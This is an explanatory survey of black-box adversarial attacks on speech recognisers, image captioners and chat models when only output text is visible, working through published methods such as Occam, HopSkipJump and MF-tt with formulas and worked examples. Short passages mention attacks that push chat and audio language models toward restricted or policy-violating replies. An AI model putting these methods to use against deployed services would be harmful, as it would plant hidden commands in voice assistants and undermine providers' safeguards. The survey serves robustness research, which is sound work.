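# Attacking generative models when only the output text is visible

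## What an attacker loses when only text comes back

A generative model produces new content in response to an input. Speech recognisers, image captioners, translation systems and chat models are generative models that return text. An adversarial attack searches for an input, often a slightly altered ordinary one, that makes the model produce a wrong or unwanted output. How the search proceeds depends on what the attacker gets back after each attempt. Researchers developed most of the classical methods on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and many of those methods also need the model's numerical confidence in each label. Users of a deployed captioner or chat model often get neither a fixed list of labels nor confidence values.

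String-only access is the case in which the attacker can submit inputs and read the final text, and nothing else.

### From an input to a string

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input (a photograph, a recording, a question) and the tokens written so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

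p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

Here z_k is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the text will be. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "dog" with a logit of 3 and "puppy" with a logit of 1. At T = 1 the probability of "dog" is 88%. At T = 2 it falls to 73%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 98%. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities.

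Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text so far and the network runs again until it produces a token that marks the end, so this process also determines the output's length.

A captioner with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens might describe a photograph as "a brown dog is running across a wide grassy field". If each word is one token, the network computes 320,000 logits to write the caption, but an attacker with string-only access sees only the ten words.

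### Adversarial inputs

An attack on a classifier is easy to define. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the definition for images: given an image x, a target class and a bound ε, find an image x′ that the model assigns to the target class and in which every pixel differs from x by less than ε. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker wants one particular output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. When the input is text, attackers usually swap words for synonyms instead of changing pixels, and measure closeness by the share of words changed or by similarity of meaning.

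### What each level of access gives

*Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts attacks on text models into gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and blind, according to how much of the model the attacker can reach. Generative models require another category, in which the attacker sees only the output text. It ranks between seeing a class label and having no access at all, but this ranking is only approximate because a sentence carries more information than a label, though it is harder to use.

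An attacker who holds the model's weights can compute gradients, that is, how a loss changes with each input value, and then move the input downhill. A strong example is the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, take as their starting point. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max{ max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ }

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the second term, Z_t is the logit of the target class t, so the inner difference measures how far the largest other logit exceeds Z_t. The constant κ sets the margin by which the attacker wants Z_t to exceed every other logit.

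An attacker who lacks the weights but sees a confidence score for every class can estimate the gradient by trial. Chen and colleagues used log-probabilities in place of the logits, moved a single pixel value up and then down by 0.0001, and divided the difference in loss by the distance between the two points. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. An image of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient this way takes 536,406 queries. Because that is impractical, the team updated small batches of pixels instead. Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies, which add random noise to the whole image and average the noise patterns, each weighted by the score it produced. Their targeted attack on a classifier of everyday photographs succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

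If only the winning label comes back, the attacker has no scores from which to estimate a gradient by finite differences. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that the usual losses are then ill-defined, so the attacker has to search for the best direction in which to move away from the original image. Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. It then takes random steps towards the original and rejects any that would make the attack fail. The method is simple but slow. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions hundreds of thousands of updates.

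Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more out of the rejected steps. Their method runs a binary search along the straight line between a misclassified image and the original until it reaches the boundary where the label flips. Around that point it tries many small random steps u_b and computes

(1/B) Σ_b φ(x′ + δu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of steps, δ their size, and φ is +1 if the attack succeeds at that point and −1 if it fails. The average points roughly along the gradient, although the attacker has seen nothing except labels. *ADBA* (2024) later dropped the exact search for the boundary. If one direction fools the model at some trial distance and another direction does not, the attacker already knows which to keep.

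Ilyas and colleagues used a different method to estimate the hidden score from labels. They added random noise to a candidate image many times and averaged how highly the target label ranked, reasoning that an image deep inside the target class keeps its label under noise. The attack had a 90% success rate and took a median of 2.7 million queries per image, over 230 times as many as when scores were visible. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that they quote for one commercial image service, that is about $6,500 an image. HopSkipJump, a later attack, needs far fewer queries, so 2.7 million is not a lower limit.

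Attackers lose a similar signal when a text classifier returns only labels. With confidence scores, they can delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the score changes. Labels alone don't allow this ranking because deleting one word rarely changes the label, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *LimeAttack*. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HQA-Attack*, therefore swap in random synonyms until the label flips, then restore original words for as long as the label stays wrong.

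In the next setting, the attacker sees only the output string. It comes with no score and isn't a label from a known list, so the attacker has to derive any number that guides the search from their own reading of the text. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) gives the most exact definition of this setting, in which the attacker can send arbitrary prompts and see the text outputs, but has no access to parameters, gradients, logits or token log-probabilities. It calls this "text-only output". Other papers use different names, so the reader has to check what access each one assumes.

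- Brendel and colleagues say "decision-based" and count both a class label and a transcribed sentence as a decision.
- *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) says "decision-only".
- Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, say "hard-label", even where a language model may answer with a label that is not on the list.
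- Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, Attend, Attack*, apply "score-based" to an attacker who sees the probability of each output word and "decision-based" to one who sees the text alone.

"Black-box" on its own is even less specific about the attacker's access. Ilyas and colleagues use it to include settings where the attacker sees the probability of every class, while Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, use "hard black-box" for a setting that allows no queries.

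### No queries: transfer through a surrogate

An attacker who cannot query the target model at all can still build the attack on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and hope that it transfers to the target. The attacker then computes any gradients on the surrogate. An attacker who can query the target can also use transfer to find a good starting point for a query-based attack.

How well an attack transfers from a surrogate depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios when the attacker builds the attack on several surrogates together. Ilyas and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples, especially targeted ones, did not always transfer. Na and colleagues trained a surrogate on the same task as the target but on different data, and allowed themselves a single attempt. Their attack succeeded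 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on two datasets of sensitive information, and 5.1% and 0.7% of the time on two spam datasets. Rival methods did worse on all four, but they were limited to ten queries, which is very few for methods that depend on them.

Attacks on captioning models depend even more clearly on similarity between the surrogate and the target. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used public image and text encoders as surrogates. An encoder turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar content similar numbers. They altered a photograph until its embedding was close to that of a target sentence, or of a picture generated from that sentence, then passed the altered photograph to other models. They reported a high success rate and described the access as black-box.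 Zeng and colleagues reclassify the attack as gray-box because the surrogate was the target model's own image encoder.

Their own comparison suggests that the distinction between gray-box and black-box matters. They scored each caption against the target text with METEOR, which measures overlap between two texts. On one of the two captioners they tested, unaltered images scored 0.201, while transferred images scored 0.414 in the gray-box version but only 0.206 in the black-box one. These are baselines in a paper that proposes a competing method, so the scores warrant some caution. Still, the gap between the two versions is large, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' own statement that transfer relies on similar models.

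### Why label-only methods stall on a caption

HopSkipJump needs the function φ, which can be computed directly from a classifier's output. The classifier has K possible outputs, and the attack has succeeded when f(x′) ≠ y, where f(x′) is the label of the altered input and y is the correct label. For the caption, there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵, possible outputs of ten tokens, and the two obvious substitutes for φ both fail.

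One possible test for success is whether the caption differs from the original. A ten-token caption stays the same only if all ten token choices do, so the boundary is as near as the nearest of the ten, and a change early in the sentence can alter everything after it. Almost any disturbance large enough to matter changes some word. The search then ends at once, perhaps with "a brown dog is running through a wide grassy field", and the attacker has achieved nothing.

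The other condition is that the caption equals the target, for example "a red truck is parked beside a tall brick building". Random changes to the dog photograph will almost never produce that exact sentence, so in practice every query returns −1. The binary search then has no successful input to start from, and the average over random steps is noise.

Brendel and colleagues wrote that Boundary Attack can use any criterion, including one based on word-error rates, as long as the attacker can find one input that already meets it, which they thought was trivial in most cases. For the caption they have a point. A photograph of a red truck beside a building is a fair starting image if the criterion accepts any caption about a red truck. But someone has to write that criterion, since the captioner does not come with one. The attack's walk toward the original input also requires inputs that can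 be blended, which works for photographs but not for sentences. And with a chat model the attacker often has no original input to stay close to, so a starting point that meets the criterion is already a finished attack.

Behind all this lie three obstacles, and the caption shows each of them.

An attacker who sees only the output text has no differentiable supervision. Suppose an alteration lowers the probability of "dog" from 88% to 55%, with "puppy" taking up the rest. An attacker with access to scores would see large progress, but under greedy decoding the caption stays the same, so the change is invisible to an attacker who sees only text. A slightly larger alteration then flips the word. Differences between nearby outputs are therefore zero almost everywhere and jump at a few places, which is why the work on commercial speech platforms treats the search as a discontinuous optimisation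 problem. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, because text is discrete, as Zeng and colleagues note. They had to convert the text into embeddings first.

**Outputs of varying length.** A classifier with K classes always returns K scores, so an attacker can compare two score vectors entry by entry. Captions vary in length, so their words may not line up. If the model drops one word and writes "a dog is running across a wide grassy field", a position-by-position comparison with the original finds a mismatch at nine of the ten positions, although the two captions are nearly identical. Any useful comparison has to align the texts first or compare their meanings.

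When a model returns text, an attacker has no fixed misclassification event to mark success. The caption "A puppy runs over the grass" shares little wording with the original caption but is still correct. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that image labels are predefined, while the correct captions for an image have "unlimited space". It uses two tests for a targeted attack. One requires the generated caption to be identical to the target, and the other requires only a METEOR score above a threshold, so the choice of threshold changes how many attacks succeed. The same problem arises when a language model does classification. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the permitted labels include "Joy" and the model answers "Happy", and whoever runs the experiment must decide whether that counts as an error. Attacks on chat models also have a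 different goal. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes attacks on classifiers as seeking misclassification and attacks on generative models as seeking harmful or policy-violating text. In the second case, there may be no correct answer to depart from.

According to *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), attacking a model is difficult when only its labels are visible, partly because small changes to the input do not change the label. Output text has the opposite problem, because it changes often and much of the change is irrelevant to the attack.

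### When the output changes and the input has not

Sampling can also change the caption when the photograph stays the same, so the attacker cannot tell from one reply whether an alteration had any effect. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% at each of the ten steps, the chance of getting it every time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Roughly four queries in ten would then return a different caption for the same photograph.

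Label-only attacks tolerate very little noise in the answers. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced a random 5% of a digit classifier's answers with wrong labels and ran HopSkipJump against it. The median alteration the attack needed rose from 0.006 to 0.022, and to 0.036 at 10% noise. A single wrong answer is enough to send a binary search to the wrong half of the line. Taking a majority vote over three repeated queries reduced the figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but required more than twice as many calls as their own method. That method estimates the local noise and adjusts the number of queries to match, and its median alteration stayed at 0.006.

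They also observe that when a classifier samples its label from its logits, an attacker can recover the underlying distribution to any precision by repeating the query. This works for ten digits but not for whole captions, because the attacker would have to estimate 10⁴⁵ frequencies and would never see most of the possible captions. Repeated queries are still useful for estimating simpler quantities, such as how often a caption mentions a truck.

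### Success criterion and string loss

Attackers get around the missing event and the missing score by writing two functions of the output string y. A success criterion C(y) equals 1 if the string counts as a successful attack and 0 if it does not. A string loss L(y) is a number that falls as the string gets closer to what the attacker wants. Let M(x′) stand for the distribution of strings that the model produces from input x′, and A for the set of inputs the attacker may use, such as all images within ε of the original. The search is then for the x′ in A that minimises

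E[L(y)], with y drawn from M(x′)

and its success rate is the probability that C(y) = 1. The attacker estimates the expectation by querying the same input n times and taking the average of L over the n replies. With greedy decoding, and no other source of randomness, one query is enough.

The published objectives fit this form with small differences. They maximise a similarity, and negating it gives a loss. Zeng and colleagues maximise the similarity S(G(x′), y_t) between the captioner's output G(x′) and a target text y_t, under a cap on the average change per pixel. Zhao and colleagues maximise the product of the output's embedding and the target's embedding.

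L and C can conflict sharply, as the running example shows. L is the number of words the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target "a red truck is parked beside a tall brick building".

| Output caption | L: word edits to target | C: exact match | C: describes a red truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| a brown dog is running across a wide grassy field | 7 | no | no |
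| a red truck parked next to a building | 5 | no | yes |
| a red dog is parked beside a tall brick building | 1 | no | no |

An attacker who ranks captions by word edits would prefer the last caption, which still describes a dog, to the middle one, which any human reader would accept as a success. An embedding-based loss would probably reverse that ranking, but the attacker would then depend on how an encoder measures similarity. An attack can also steadily lower its loss without ever meeting its success criterion, so similarity scores and success rates measure different things.

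Averaging over decoding randomness takes more queries, but it gives the attacker a smoother objective. The loss L changes in jumps as the input changes. The expected loss is the sum, over all strings, of each string's probability times its loss, and it changes smoothly because the probabilities do, as long as the model samples. Repeated queries can therefore recover part of the signal that greedy decoding hides. When decoding is greedy, adding random noise to the input can serve the same purpose. Ilyas and colleagues used such noise to build a proxy score from labels, and Zhao and colleagues use random changes to the image to estimate a gradient from text alone.

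## Speech transcription: success as an exact match

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript. An attacker who wants a voice-controlled device to carry out a command can easily define success as a transcript that matches the command word for word. With an exact-match test for the dog photograph, the search had no successful input to start from. For speech, the attacker can make one in seconds, because text-to-speech software can read any sentence aloud.

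Occam, the attack Zheng, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, depends on this. It targets commercial transcription services. Three of the five they tested (Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek) returned only the transcript. Google and Microsoft also returned a confidence score, but Occam doesn't use it.

### An objective with a cliff in it

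The attacker has a harmless recording x, such as a song, and wants an altered version x* that sounds like x but produces the target transcript y*. Occam looks for the x* that minimises

L(x*) = D(x*, x) if f(x*) = y*, and +∞ otherwise

Here f(x*) is the transcript the service returns, and D is the distance between the two recordings. L measures this audio distance and is not a string loss. The transcript only determines whether the distance counts.

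Suppose the target is "turn off the light" and the service returns "turn on the light". L is infinite, just as it would be for silence, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a total failure. Zheng and colleagues describe a very small region of recordings that match the target and a large region of recordings that don't. L is infinite throughout the large region, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction to move in. L is discontinuous at the border, where a tiny change to the waveform can alter one word and send L from a modest number to infinity. Inside the small region L is smooth, and the attacker can compute D without calling the service, so queries are needed only to find the border.

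### From the command back to the song

The search starts from a synthesised recording of the command, which meets the criterion but sounds nothing like the song. A binary search along the straight line between the two recordings finds a mixture that the service still transcribes as the command. Occam then makes small random changes and keeps those that bring the recording closer to the song while the transcript stays the same. It can reject a change that moves the recording away from the song without querying the service. Boundary Attack does much the same with images.

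Occam chooses its random changes with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws each change from a bell-shaped distribution. After every success, it reshapes the distribution so that later changes tend to be larger in directions that have already worked. CMA-ES works poorly on very long inputs. Recognisers typically take 16,000 samples per second, so a six-second recording has 96,000 values, and a full table of how each value varies with every other would have about nine billion entries. A random change to all 96,000 values is also unlikely to succeed, because some part of it will probably damage the command.

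Occam therefore divides the values into groups, which makes each search much smaller. It alters one group, keeps the best values found so far for all the others, and sends the complete recording to the service. If the altered version is better, it becomes the starting point for the next group. Some values may need to change together, and a fixed division could keep them in separate groups throughout. So Occam regroups the values as it goes, sometimes by position in time and sometimes at random, and favours the groupings and group sizes that have recently led to the most progress.

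### What the 100% measures

Occam succeeded for all ten target commands on all five services. It used 30,000 queries, or 10,000 on Google. The mean signal-to-noise ratio was 14.37 decibels, which corresponds to an original recording about 27 times as powerful as the attacker's alteration.

A 100% success rate says little about how good an attack is, because an attack that starts from a success and rejects every failure will end with a success, however little progress it makes. The five other decision-based attacks in the comparison also scored 100%, but their alterations were much louder than Occam's, with mean signal-to-noise ratios from 6.17 to 8.53 decibels. One of the five used CMA-ES without groups and reached 7.11 decibels. Its noise was about five times as powerful as Occam's, which is good evidence that the grouping helps.

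An exact match on the transcript doesn't measure whether people notice speech in the recording or understand the command. Whether 14 decibels is enough to keep them from noticing depends on who is listening. When Zheng and colleagues played Occam recordings to 30 volunteers, the volunteers noticed speech in 26% of cases at 16 decibels, 59% at 12 and 95% at 6. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several members of the Occam team, got a less favorable result when they reran Occam in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They reached 12.54 decibels, and their listeners noticed speech 79% of the time through loudspeakers and 95% of the time through headphones, although they often couldn't make out the command.

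The recordings were also fragile. Averaging each sample with its immediate neighbours cut Occam's success from 100% to 20%, and averaging over a slightly wider window cut it to zero. This is to be expected, because the objective rewards moving the audio closer to the song until the system only just transcribes the command.

### The earlier attacks

Zheng and colleagues compare Occam with earlier attacks on speech recognisers. Taori and colleagues, and later the selective gradient estimation attack (SGEA), used prediction scores, the numbers from the recogniser's last layer. Devil's Whisper used the confidence score that some commercial services return with a transcript.

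| Attack | Attacker sees | Queries | Success | Commercial target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | prediction scores | about 300,000 | under 40% | no |
| SGEA | prediction scores | about 300,000 | 100% | no |
| Devil's Whisper | confidence scores | about 1,500 | about 50% | yes |
| Occam | transcript only | about 30,000 | 100% | yes |

An attacker who sees prediction scores can ignore them, so hiding the scores can't reduce the number of queries an attack needs. The attacks without scores in the table used a tenth as many queries, but the rows differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of hiding scores. The attacks that used prediction scores ran against an open recogniser, and the other two ran against commercial services. Devil's Whisper also trains a surrogate model and uses it to build its recordings, so its queries serve a different purpose.

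The 50% figure for Devil's Whisper comes from Zheng and colleagues' own rerun. Three of the five services they tested returned no confidence scores, so they left out the step that needs them. The attack produced 13 of 20 commands on the two services with scores and 14 of 30 on the three without. The query counts are also approximate. Fang and colleagues' summary of the field lists about 10,000 queries for Occam and about 100,000 for SGEA.

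A fairer comparison is Zheng and colleagues' test of several attacks on DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, with up to 200,000 queries each. Taori and colleagues' method succeeded 10% of the time and SGEA 63%, both with mean ratios above 18 decibels. Occam succeeded every time, but its mean ratio was only 12.65 decibels. The score-based attacks could fail because they had to search for audio that would be transcribed as the command. Occam starts with audio that already is, so its only risk was that the added noise would stay loud.

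### When any wrong transcript will do

An untargeted attacker has a much easier criterion. In Occam's objective, the condition f(x*) = y* becomes f(x*) ≠ f(x), which any change to the transcript satisfies. On the same five commercial services, all six decision-based attacks succeeded every time with 200 queries. Occam's mean signal-to-noise ratio was about 32 decibels, roughly 18 higher than in the targeted test, which corresponds to about 60 times less noise power. Its grouping also mattered little here, since the plain evolutionary attack performed nearly as well as Occam, and Boundary Attack beat Occam on iFlytek.

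With a criterion this loose, the attacker can build a smooth objective out of transcripts that change in jumps. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, describe an alteration by a direction θ and a size λ. For each direction they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x)

The distance g(θ) is how far the attacker can push the recording in direction θ before the transcript changes. Whether the transcript changes is a yes-or-no result, but g(θ) is a number that usually changes only a little when the direction turns slightly. The attacker measures it by stepping outwards until a word changes, then running a binary search over the last step.

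Each measurement of the distance g takes several queries, so the NP-Attack method measures g for a batch of directions and trains a small neural network to predict g from the direction. The attacker can compute gradients through this network, and uses them to search for directions with a short predicted distance without querying the recogniser. NP-Attack then checks those directions against the real recogniser and retrains the network on the results. The network has much less to learn than a surrogate recogniser would, because it doesn't have to produce a transcript.

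Biolková and Nguyen tested this on 100 audiobook clips of five to ten words, all of which the target recogniser had transcribed correctly. With 5,000 queries, NP-Attack matched SignOpt, an existing decision-based attack. For both, the largest change to any sample averaged 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1. NP-Attack was faster, needing only about 100 queries when they allowed changes of up to 0.1. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.4 decibels, but they compute it from the two signals' peaks instead of their power, so it isn't comparable with Occam's.

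### Counting the errors

A transcript with one wrong word and a transcript of pure nonsense both count as successes for NP-Attack. To tell them apart, the attacker needs a graded measure. One is the edit distance, which is the count of word edits from the caption example. Word error rate divides that count by the length of the reference transcript:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Character error rate counts characters instead of words.

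Suppose someone says "turn off the light" and the recogniser returns "turn on the light". Exact match shows only that the two differ. The edit distance is one word out of four, so the word error rate is 25%. Changing "off" to "on" takes two character edits, so the character error rate is 2/18, or 11%. This result is a success for an untargeted attacker who accepts any change, but not for one who requires a word error rate of at least 50%.

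As with the captions, neither measure accounts for meaning. "Turn on the light" and "please turn off the light" both have a word error rate of 25%, although only the first changes the request.

Biolková and Nguyen varied the word error rate an attack had to cause to count as successful, and found that the success rate fell as this threshold rose. They attribute this to the attacker having to change words the recogniser transcribes with high confidence as well as low-confidence ones. An untargeted success rate therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

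A targeted attacker could also start from the song and use edit distance as a string loss, trying to bring the transcript closer to the command. Occam's loss changes only when the transcript matches exactly, while edit distance would change in a few steps along the way. But it would stay constant between steps, giving the attacker no guidance on how to reach the next one. Zheng and colleagues dismiss one earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm because its transcripts still had a fairly high word error rate after many rounds. Starting from a synthesised command avoids this search because the transcript already matches the command.

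### Cheaper attacks after Occam

By 2024, the main complaint about Occam was the number of queries it needed. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) quote a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, which puts 30,000 queries at about $120. They add that thousands of nearly identical recordings might alert the provider, and that an update to the recogniser can stop a finished recording from working. They trace these problems to the search method, which changes the raw waveform with no guarantee that this will shift what the recogniser extracts from it.

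ALIF instead works inside a text-to-speech model, which converts a sentence into an embedding and then turns the embedding into sound. The search again starts from speech that the commercial service transcribes correctly, and ALIF alters the command's embedding to make the speech progressively harder for people to understand. The attacker owns the text-to-speech model and can compute gradients on it, so they need the commercial service only to check that the transcript still matches the command exactly.

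With its best settings, ALIF produced exact matches in 46 of 48 cases (95.8%) across Amazon, Azure, iFlytek and Tencent, using about 35 queries per recording. Cheng and colleagues made ten recordings for each command and kept the best, so each command probably took nearer 350 queries in total, still about a hundredth of the number Occam used.

But ALIF solves an easier problem. Occam's recording has to stay close to a particular harmless one, while ALIF's only has to be hard to understand, however strange it sounds. In terms of the general search problem, the two attacks have the same success criterion but different sets of allowed inputs. ALIF's recordings weren't always unintelligible, though. When 20 volunteers wrote down what they heard, their word error rate was 80%, but it was only 55% for the five native English speakers.

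Cheng and colleagues made a set of working recordings in October 2022 and tested them again three months later. All of them still worked on Amazon, 94% on Tencent, 92% on Azure and 74% on iFlytek.

Fang and colleagues used no queries. They built their recordings using four open recognisers of different designs as surrogates. Like Occam, their attack starts with audio of the command, but it turns the volume down and lays the command under a song. They counted any word error as a failure and ignored only capitalisation. The recordings worked for all ten commands on Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI's Whisper service, with a mean ratio of 21.91 decibels. When they reran Occam, it also succeeded with all ten commands on all four services, but it needed 30,000 queries and left far more noise. The success rate of their own attack fell to 81% with a single surrogate, so the variety of surrogates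 mattered. The scoring was generous, since a command counted as a success if at least one recording worked.

Zheng and colleagues had assumed that recordings transfer poorly between recognisers, which was a fair reading of the evidence in 2021. But if four well-chosen surrogates can do better without any feedback, as this result suggests, then Occam needed 30,000 queries because of its search method rather than because the scores were hidden.

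### Newer recognisers and audio language models

More recent work on Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recogniser, has mostly focused on untargeted errors. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies short audio snippets that make Whisper end its transcript early. Every missing word counts as a deletion, so an empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a muting attack of this kind raised the word error rate of an undefended Whisper-small to 99.5%. After adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked recordings, the rate was 6.1%, compared with 5.7% for clean speech. The paper's own attack alters a learned representation of the speech and then synthesises a new recording from it. It produced word error rates of 75% on the undefended model and 71% on the defended one. The same recordings, built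 using only Whisper-small, produced rates of 53% on the much larger Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design. All of these are open models. The attack sends no queries to its targets, so the results measure transfer, not how well a search like Occam's would work against the same defences.

Audio language models usually answer speech instead of transcribing it. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, steered one such model, Qwen2-Audio, towards outputs they chose, but they needed access to the component that converts sound into embeddings. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the text of the reply. In that paper, an attack succeeds if the reply contains or endorses restricted content, so many different replies would qualify.

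## Image captions: estimating a gradient from text similarity

Occam could use exact match because it started from a synthesised command. An attacker on a captioner more often starts with an ordinary photograph and an unrelated target sentence, and wants the photograph to look unchanged. Zhao and colleagues therefore score each returned caption by its similarity to the target. Their query-based attack, MF-tt (matching text-text features), uses these scores to estimate in which direction to change the pixel values.

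### The score

MF-tt needs a text encoder that the attacker can run at home. Zhao and colleagues use encoders such as CLIP, a public pair of models, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. If c(x) is the caption for image x, y* the target caption and g the text encoder, the score is the inner product of the two embeddings:

F(x) = g(c(x)) · g(y*)

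The attacker computes it by multiplying the embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. The attack looks for the x that maximises F without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255.

Comparing captions by their embeddings solves two of the obstacles from the first section. An embedding has the same number of entries whether the caption has six words or sixteen, so the attacker doesn't have to align the captions. A paraphrase of the target also scores well even if it shares few words with it. Computing the score requires no extra queries.

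Unrelated captions still score well above zero, though. Zhao and colleagues paired photographs with target captions at random, and the captions of the unaltered photographs had an average similarity to the targets of between 0.39 and 0.46, depending on the captioner. The average also depends on the encoder. For the same set of unrelated captions, one CLIP text encoder gave 0.499 and another gave 0.344. A score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated captions score with the same encoder.

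Altered images can also fool an encoder, which is a good reason to apply it to text instead. When Zhao and colleagues altered photographs to match target sentences directly, one CLIP model rated the results closer to those sentences (0.570) than pictures generated from the sentences themselves (0.313), yet the alterations barely changed most captioners' output. In MF-tt, the encoder reads only sentences that the captioner wrote, so the attacker can't adjust pixels directly to exploit its errors.

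### Deriving the estimator

The attacker can compute F but not its gradient, because the gradient would have to pass through the captioner. The random gradient-free method estimates the gradient using only values of F.

Take a list δ of random numbers, one for each pixel value, independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. Add a small multiple of it, σδ, to the image. If F is differentiable and σ is small, then

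F(x + σδ) − F(x) ≈ σ (δ · ∇F)

Dividing by σ leaves δ · ∇F, the slope of F in the direction δ. This is one number, and the attacker wants one for every pixel value, so the next step multiplies it by δ. Entry i of the result is

Σ_j δ_i δ_j ∂F/∂x_j

Averaged over many random δ, the product δ_i δ_j is 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same. Every term except ∂F/∂x_i drops out, which means that the average of (δ · ∇F) δ is the gradient itself. With N random draws in place of the full average, the estimate is

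∇F(x) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σ_n [F(x + σδ_n) − F(x)] δ_n

Each draw takes one query, and F(x) takes one more. The formula closely resembles HopSkipJump's, except that it weights each random step by the change in similarity instead of by +1 or −1. If the target is a truck, a step that changes the caption from a dog to a car gets a positive weight, even though the caption still doesn't match the target.

### What happens when σ shrinks

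Zhao and colleagues remark that the approximation becomes unbiased as σ goes to zero and N goes to infinity. If F is differentiable, the bias does vanish as σ goes to zero. Increasing N makes the estimate less noisy without changing its mean. Under deterministic decoding, however, F changes only when a word in the output changes, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

For example, suppose x is a single pixel value. When x is below 1, the caption describes the dog and the score is 0.45. When x is 1 or more, the caption describes the truck and the score is 0.85. The attacker starts at x = 0.9 and tries one step in each direction, so N = 2 and δ is +1 and then −1.

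| σ | Score at 0.9 − σ | Score at 0.9 + σ | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

With σ = 0.01, both steps give the dog caption and the estimate is 0. This is correct, since the derivative at 0.9 is 0, and it is consistent with the earlier remark about bias. But it gives the attacker no direction to move, even though the truck caption is only 0.1 away. With σ = 0.2, the step to the right reaches the truck caption, and the estimate is (0.85 − 0.45) / 0.4 = 1.0. At exactly x = 1, the estimate would be 0.2/σ, which is 20 at σ = 0.01. As σ approaches 0, the estimate therefore becomes 0 almost everywhere and grows without limit at the points where the caption changes.

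The 1.0 is the exact slope of a different function, the average of F over a window reaching σ to either side of x, rather than a poor estimate of the slope of F itself. At x = 0.9 the window runs from 0.7 to 1.1, a quarter of it lies beyond the jump, and the average score is 0.55. At x = 0.91 the average is 0.56, because averaging replaces the jump with a gradual rise whose slope is 1.0.

Gaussian noise, which Zhao and colleagues used, does the same with a softer window. The smoothed score is

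F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σδ)]

and for any F with bounded values, jumps included, its gradient equals the average of [F(x + σδ) − F(x)] δ / σ. The estimator is therefore unbiased at every σ and every N, provided one takes it to be estimating the gradient of F_σ. What σ controls is how far the smoothed score departs from the real one. If σ is too small the ramp is so narrow that the attacker is probably not standing on it. If it is too large, the window takes in images far from the current one and the ramp flattens out, as in the last row of the table. In the one-pixel example with Gaussian noise, the slope at x = 0.9 is steepest when σ is 0.1, exactly the distance to the jump. An attacker doesn't know that distance in advance.

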